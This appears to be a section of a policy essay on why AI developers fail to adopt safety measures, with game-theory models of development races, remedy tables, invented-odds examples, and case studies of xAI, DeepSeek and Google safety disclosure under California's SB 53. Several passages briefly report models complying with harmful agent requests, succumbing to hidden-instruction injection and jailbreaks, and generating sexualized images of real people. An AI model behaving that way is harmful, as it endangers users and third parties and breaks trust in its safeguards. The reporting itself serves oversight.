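Anthropic's leaders were already worried when the company supported the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The company added its stricter weapons safeguards months before the trial had results, so it didn't need the results to make that decision. A pause depended on what its rivals did, and no laboratory trial could change that.

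The early sign of a misread cause is that a developer's leaders quickly agree with a study but keep the same release schedule. They praise it, repeat its conclusions in speeches and ask for a larger one. The study may still be worth finishing if a legislator or a skeptical rival is waiting for it. Otherwise the money would be better spent on work toward a common rule for developers.

### When a sanction suits the race

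A regulator who correctly identifies race pressure can still do harm by punishing developers in the wrong race. The Anh Han and colleagues have built a series of models of this problem, in which two developers compete and each is either always careful or always careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates the basic model and extends it.

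The models use evolutionary game theory, in which many developers play against one another and those that earn less tend to copy those that earn more. Profitable habits therefore spread, without any assumption that developers calculate the best move. Careless developers save the cost of precautions and move s times as fast as careful ones. With probability p, a disaster wipes out everything a careless developer has earned.

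In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Call the prize B and the number of rounds a careful developer needs to finish W. Two careful developers share the prize, which gives each of them B/2W per round. Two careless ones finish sooner but may lose everything, so each can expect (1 − p)sB/2W. Being careful is therefore better for the pair if

p > 1 − 1/s

But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the careful one gets nothing. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be either type will earn more by being careful only if

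p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent:

| Chance of disaster in a short race | Best for the two developers together | What spreads without regulation | Effect of a sanction on carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Being careless | Being careless | Slows progress that the model counts as worth the risk |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Being careless | Helps |
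| Above 78% | Being careful | Being careful | Mostly unnecessary |

A long race can go wrong in the opposite direction. The prize is so distant that developers care mainly about the income from each round. Cimpeanu and colleagues give an example in which two developers share an income of 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and customers have a 50 percent chance of discovering that a developer is careless and abandoning its product. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, two careful developers earn 1 each, while two careless ones would expect 1.2 each. But a careful developer facing a careless one earns 1.8, because it gets all the customers if they discover its rival is careless. Both therefore stay careful, although both would earn more if neither did. A sanction could only entrench their caution, and the researchers conclude that a regulator should encourage innovation here instead.

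The conclusion holds only if disasters hurt nobody except careless developers, because the model counts no other losses. If outsiders also lost as much as the whole prize in a short-race disaster, the risk of disaster above which being careful is better for everyone would fall from 33 to about 17 percent. If they lost ten times the prize, it would fall to 3 percent. The warning against excessive sanctions therefore applies best to products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, and it is a poor argument against rules on weapons or loss of control.

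The paper's own contribution is to vary which developers compete with each other. When the researchers placed developers on a grid, so that each competed with only four neighbors, the results hardly changed. When a few developers had many more connections than the rest, carelessness became less common under almost all conditions. This suggests that a regulator could influence a whole industry by acting on its best-connected companies. However, the simulations used between 100 and 1,024 developers, far more than the handful of leading AI companies.

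A regulator can check whether a sanction is the wrong kind by looking at which companies stop developing AI. If makers of low-risk products leave the market and serious incidents don't become less frequent, the sanction is probably suppressing useful work.

### Warning signs and when to stop

A remedy can disappoint at first even when the diagnosis is right, because it may be too weak. A fine of $1 million may fail where one of $500 million would work. The reformer should check whether the remedy has removed the suspected cause before changing course.

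The reformer should also choose a stopping point in advance, because people who have spent a year on a remedy can nearly always find a reason to continue for another. The stopping points below are rules of thumb. Most depend on a specific release or deadline so that outsiders can see when they have passed.

| Remedy applied | True cause | Likely result | Early sign | Stop and diagnose again when |
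|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Race pressure, with a gain from cheating | Companies keep only the cheap promises | Reports list procedures and no results | The first expensive promise falls due and companies miss it |
| Mandate | Inexperience | Paper compliance | Near-perfect reported compliance, but no model changes | Staff can't carry out the measure in front of an inspector |
| Heavy fines | An honest mistake or a reasonable objection | Concealment and minimal effort | The company volunteers fewer problems | An inspector finds a serious problem that the company knew about |
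| Binding target | Nobody can build the measure yet | Distorted assessments | The company redefines the threshold as its models approach it | Engineers can't describe a workable plan |
| Evidence | Race pressure, or leaders who accept the risk | Lost time | Leaders agree at once and change nothing | The result they said would change their minds arrives, and they still refuse |
| Subsidy | Disbelief or race pressure | The money pays for other work, or the developer takes new risks | The company asks for general funding and avoids naming a measure | A release goes out without the measure after it has become free |
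| More power for the safety team | Race pressure that the safety chief also feels | The same decisions under a different name | The safety chief never uses the new power | The safety chief approves a release without the measure and cites rivals |
| Training | Disbelief | Skills that nobody uses | Staff succeed in exercises but get no time for the real work | The next model goes out without the measure |

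## Choosing when causes are mixed or uncertain

A reformer who has looked for evidence against each possible cause may still not know which one keeps a safety measure from being used. The choice of remedy then depends on how likely each cause is and how well each remedy would work if that cause were the real one.

### A choice with invented odds

Suppose a reformer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that race pressure is keeping a developer from using a safety measure, a 30 percent chance that the obstacle is cost, and a 20 percent chance that it is disbelief. The reformer can afford only one remedy. The table shows each remedy's chance of getting the measure adopted, and all the numbers are invented:

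| Remedy | If the cause is race pressure | If it is cost | If it is disbelief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Cheaper method | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Evidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

Weighting the mandate's chance of success under each cause by the probability of that cause gives an average of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.52. The mandate is the best choice even though another remedy would do better under two of the three causes. A broad remedy can beat a precise one when the cause is uncertain, because a penalty gives a developer some reason to comply whatever its original reason for refusing.

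If the reformer could learn the true cause first, they would pick the best remedy for it. Their chance of success would then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.63, which is 0.11 higher than without the diagnosis.

A real investigation is worth less because it can be wrong. Suppose it gives the true cause 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent of the time. The chance of success then rises only to 0.56. If the finding is disbelief, the reformer should still choose the mandate, because a third of such findings would be wrong. Only a finding that cost is the obstacle would change the decision, so the reformer could save money by investigating cost alone.

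These figures assume that the legislature will pass the mandate. If it has only a 30 percent chance of passing, the mandate's average falls to 0.16 and the cheaper method becomes the best single choice. The mandate needs about a 62 percent chance of passing to be the best choice. But a reformer certain that race pressure was the cause should still work for the unlikely law, since its 0.18 chance of success would exceed the cheaper method's 0.1.

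Someone who has the resources to use two remedies may not need a diagnosis. If a mandate that is sure to pass and a cheaper method succeed or fail independently under each cause, using both gives a 0.70 chance of success, which is higher than the chance from a perfect diagnosis followed by one remedy. Using both matters even more when two causes are present and each is enough to stop the developer from using the safety measure, a case the table doesn't cover.

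### xAI's late start

It can be uncertain why developers don't publish safety test results when a new model comes out. These results usually appear in a "model card" or "system card", a document that describes the model. xAI, DeepSeek and Google have followed this practice to very different degrees, and explanations of why are hypotheses except where a company has stated its reasons.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI gave no results, although in Seoul in May 2024 it had promised to be open about its risk assessments.

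xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, more than a month after the release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post from AI Lab Watch, describes the card that xAI published that month as its first. Others soon followed, including xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes some unflattering results. Grok 4.20 went along with harmful requests in 30 percent of one set of tests for AI agents, and a third of the attacks that hid instructions in an agent's material succeeded. It also scored 54 percent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, compared with a human baseline of 22 percent. xAI was evidently willing to publish bad news by then. However, the card has no test results for image generation, which had caused the scandal a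 few months earlier, even though the model can use an image tool. xAI also describes the model as already public, so the card may have come out after the release.

Inexperience explains this record fairly well, since xAI had never written a model card before August 2025 and then published several. Race pressure fits too, because waiting for a card would have delayed Grok 4. Disbelief in the danger is less likely, given that Elon Musk has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014. He may still doubt that publishing test results makes anyone safer.

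xAI has declared its reasons for opposing a different disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) reports that xAI sued, arguing that the law would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods and that consumers care little about such details. A federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard the dispute on November 18 and hadn't published a decision ten days later.

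The first argument is about race pressure and the second is about whether disclosure is useful. Neither is strong evidence about safety tests, because a company's lawyers use whatever arguments might win. The worry about competitors is also weaker for test results, which reveal much less about how a company trained its model.

### DeepSeek's private tests

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has made less visible progress. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had published by July 2025 and found no tests of chemical or biological dangers for DeepSeek's R1. The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published for V4 in April covers the models' design, license, intended uses and training data but has no safety test results. DeepSeek may have published results elsewhere.

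DeepSeek seems to test its models. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report that the company privately assessed the models' frontier risks. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and DeepSeek didn't comment. If the sources were right, neither a lack of skill nor the cost of testing explains why the results stayed private.

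Experts gave Chang and Hsiao an explanation that is not among the five causes. They said Chinese companies avoid publicizing risks because regulators and investors may turn against a model that looks dangerous. American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. In the adoption condition, the harm from an alarmed regulator would add to c, and investors who moved to a rival would add to r. Neither free tests nor staff training would reduce that fear. Chinese regulators could reduce it by promising not to punish candid reports, or by requiring reports from every developer so that no company looked unusually dangerous for publishing one.

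This fear can't be decisive for every Chinese company, since Z.ai publicly cited safety when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek may also doubt the danger, or doubt that publication would reduce it. A neutral institute could test these explanations by offering to review the results in confidence. A company that feared only publicity would have good reason to accept.

Outsiders don't have to wait for an answer, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them. The US agency NIST says its testing center, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tests by a neutral country would be more persuasive,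 because the US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. Outside tests also come too late to affect the release of the model they examine.

### Google's delay and its summaries

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) quoted a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments.

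Google published safety information much sooner for its next major model. It released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February. But Zvi complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google tested that model for severe risks and then gave readers only a quick summary. Google's problem may therefore have changed from late publication to missing detail, and the two could have different causes.

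Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so inexperience and the cost of testing are poor explanations for the three-week delay in publishing the model card. Google may have been unwilling to hold back a competitive model while its staff wrote the card. Or its safety staff may have wanted to wait but lacked the authority to delay the release. The details missing from the card may have a third cause, such as fear that publishing them would help attackers or embarrass the company.

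Cost may still influence how many tests Google runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that a less capable model is unlikely to reach a danger threshold that the stronger one didn't. That seems a sensible saving, provided Flash really is weaker at the dangerous tasks.

The table lists the likelier explanations for each company and an observation that would favor each one:

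| Developer | Possible cause | Remedy | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Inexperience | Report templates and help from outside testers | The first card took weeks to write after the tests, and later ones took days |
| xAI | Race pressure | A duty to publish that also binds its rivals | Staff could have finished the card in time, but xAI wouldn't delay the release |
| xAI | Doubt that publishing helps | Examples of published results that led to safer models | Its cards contain only what the law requires, even after they become easy to write |
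| DeepSeek | Fear of regulators and investors | Protection for candid reports, or a duty on all Chinese developers | It shares results in confidence but not in public |
| DeepSeek | Doubt about the danger or about publishing | Evidence from testers it trusts | It rejects confidential review and can't name a practical objection |
| Google | Race pressure | A duty to publish that also binds its rivals | The safety chief could have delayed the release but cited competitors |
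| Google | Weak safety team | Authority to hold a release until the report is out | Safety staff asked for a delay and executives refused |
| Google | Fear of revealing details | A full report to a regulator and a shorter public one | It gives the regulator results that it leaves out of the public report |

Most of these observations require access to a company's records or staff, but an outsider can still see that a duty to publish would help with several of the causes at xAI and Google.

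California's SB 53 now imposes that duty. A developer must publish its report before or when it releases a new frontier model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the report must include the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and in October 2025 they thought DeepSeek's latest models fell below that threshold. DeepSeek therefore needs a different remedy, at least until it trains a model above the threshold or California lowers it.

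The improvement at xAI and Google can't all be credited to SB 53. Both companies were publishing results before the law took effect. They may have been preparing for it, but they had also faced public criticism, and the EU's rules for the most capable models had begun to apply 18 days before the date on Grok 4's card.

Publishing a card also doesn't make a developer safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave Google DeepMind a C and failed xAI and DeepSeek. Neither company that failed had answered the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades.

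### Which remedy should come first

A remedy that has little chance now may become feasible if another comes first. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have created new liability for harms and required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then commissioned a group of experts to study the subject. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Newsom signed SB 53 a few months later.

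The experts' evidence may have helped SB 53 become law, but the bill also required much less than SB 1047. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 1047 had included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and bans on deploying some models. Legislators also removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. This sequence fits the idea that evidence should come before a law, but the effect of the evidence can't be separated from that of the weaker text.

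A weaker law can be the better choice if it is more likely to pass. In the invented example, the strong mandate averaged 0.16 when it had a 30 percent chance of passing. A disclosure law half as effective but with a 90 percent chance of passing would average 0.23. The cheaper method would still do better than both, at 0.32, so a reformer should compare a feasible law with the other remedies as well as with their preferred law.

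Safety measures should also be made quick and inexpensive before a law requires them, because that makes the law easier to pass. Many developers were already publishing model cards when California required safety reports, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that a developer whose existing cards contain the required information already complies. A law requiring an eight-week laboratory trial before each release would meet much stronger resistance unless someone first found a quicker version.

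A developer's staff should be able to carry out a safety measure before the deadline for using it. xAI had published several model cards by the time SB 53 took effect. If the duty had begun on the day xAI released Grok 4, the company might have complied only on paper. A new developer could avoid this by writing a practice report on an older model before penalties begin.

The order also affects how much a reformer learns from a failure. If the reformer in the invented example tries the cheaper method and it fails, then by Bayes' rule the probability of race pressure rises from 50 to 66 percent and the probability of cost falls from 30 to 13 percent. If the mandate fails instead, the probability of race pressure falls to 42 percent and that of cost rises to 38 percent, which leaves the reformer less certain than before. A precise remedy can therefore be worth trying first if it is quick and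 cheap, even if a broad one is more likely to work.

### Whether diagnosis is an excuse for delay

Critics may object that developers can use the search for the right cause to delay every remedy. A company that dislikes a proposed law can ask for another study and keep releasing models while researchers argue about its motives.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The objection is strongest when the harm is already under way. When Grok was producing sexualized images of real people, a regulator didn't need to know whether xAI had been careless or inexperienced before ordering it to stop.

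The invented example can be used to estimate roughly how long a diagnosis is worth waiting for. Suppose a safety measure will be useful for 24 months, after which new models will make it obsolete. Acting at once with the mandate gives 0.52 × 24, or about 12.5 expected months of use. A perfect diagnosis raises the chance of success to 0.63, but it is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about four months. An investigation that is right 80 percent of the time is worth waiting for only if it takes less than two months.

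The reformer can also act while investigating, because some remedies help with several causes and show which one is actually holding developers back. For example, a duty to publish test results covers rivals too, so no company has to delay a release alone. It also gives safety staff a legal reason to insist on finishing the report, shows newcomers what a good report looks like, and gives doubters evidence from models other than their own. Ziosi and colleagues describe producing such evidence for later policies as a main purpose of SB 53.

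The company's response to the duty then helps identify the cause. If it publishes detailed results on the first day the law applies, it already had the ability, and the obstacle was probably race pressure or indifference. If it misses the deadline but accepts help and publishes a good report the next time, inexperience is more likely. If it publishes alarming results and releases the model unchanged, it does not lack testing skill, but its leaders may doubt the danger or fear their rivals.

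A duty also makes a missing report easier to challenge. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The allegation doesn't prove a violation, but California's attorney general can now ask whether OpenAI ran the assessment, and the answer would narrow the possible causes.

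Disclosure isn't enough by itself. Stanford Law School argues that SB 53 mostly reveals what companies intend to do, but catastrophic risks call for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance. Ziosi and colleagues agree that more should follow the law, though they are more hopeful about it. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped lead the expert report behind SB 53, so he has a reason to favor the approach. Legislators could also use a disclosure law as an excuse to do nothing more.

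The harder a remedy is to reverse, the longer the reformer should investigate before using it. A subsidy that might speed up a race deserves a careful diagnosis first, while a mistaken order to publish existing test results does little lasting harm. In either case, the reformer can choose a default remedy at the start and set a date when it will take effect unless the investigation finds a reason to change it. A developer that wants a different remedy then has to produce evidence before that date, and can't delay the default just by asking for more time.
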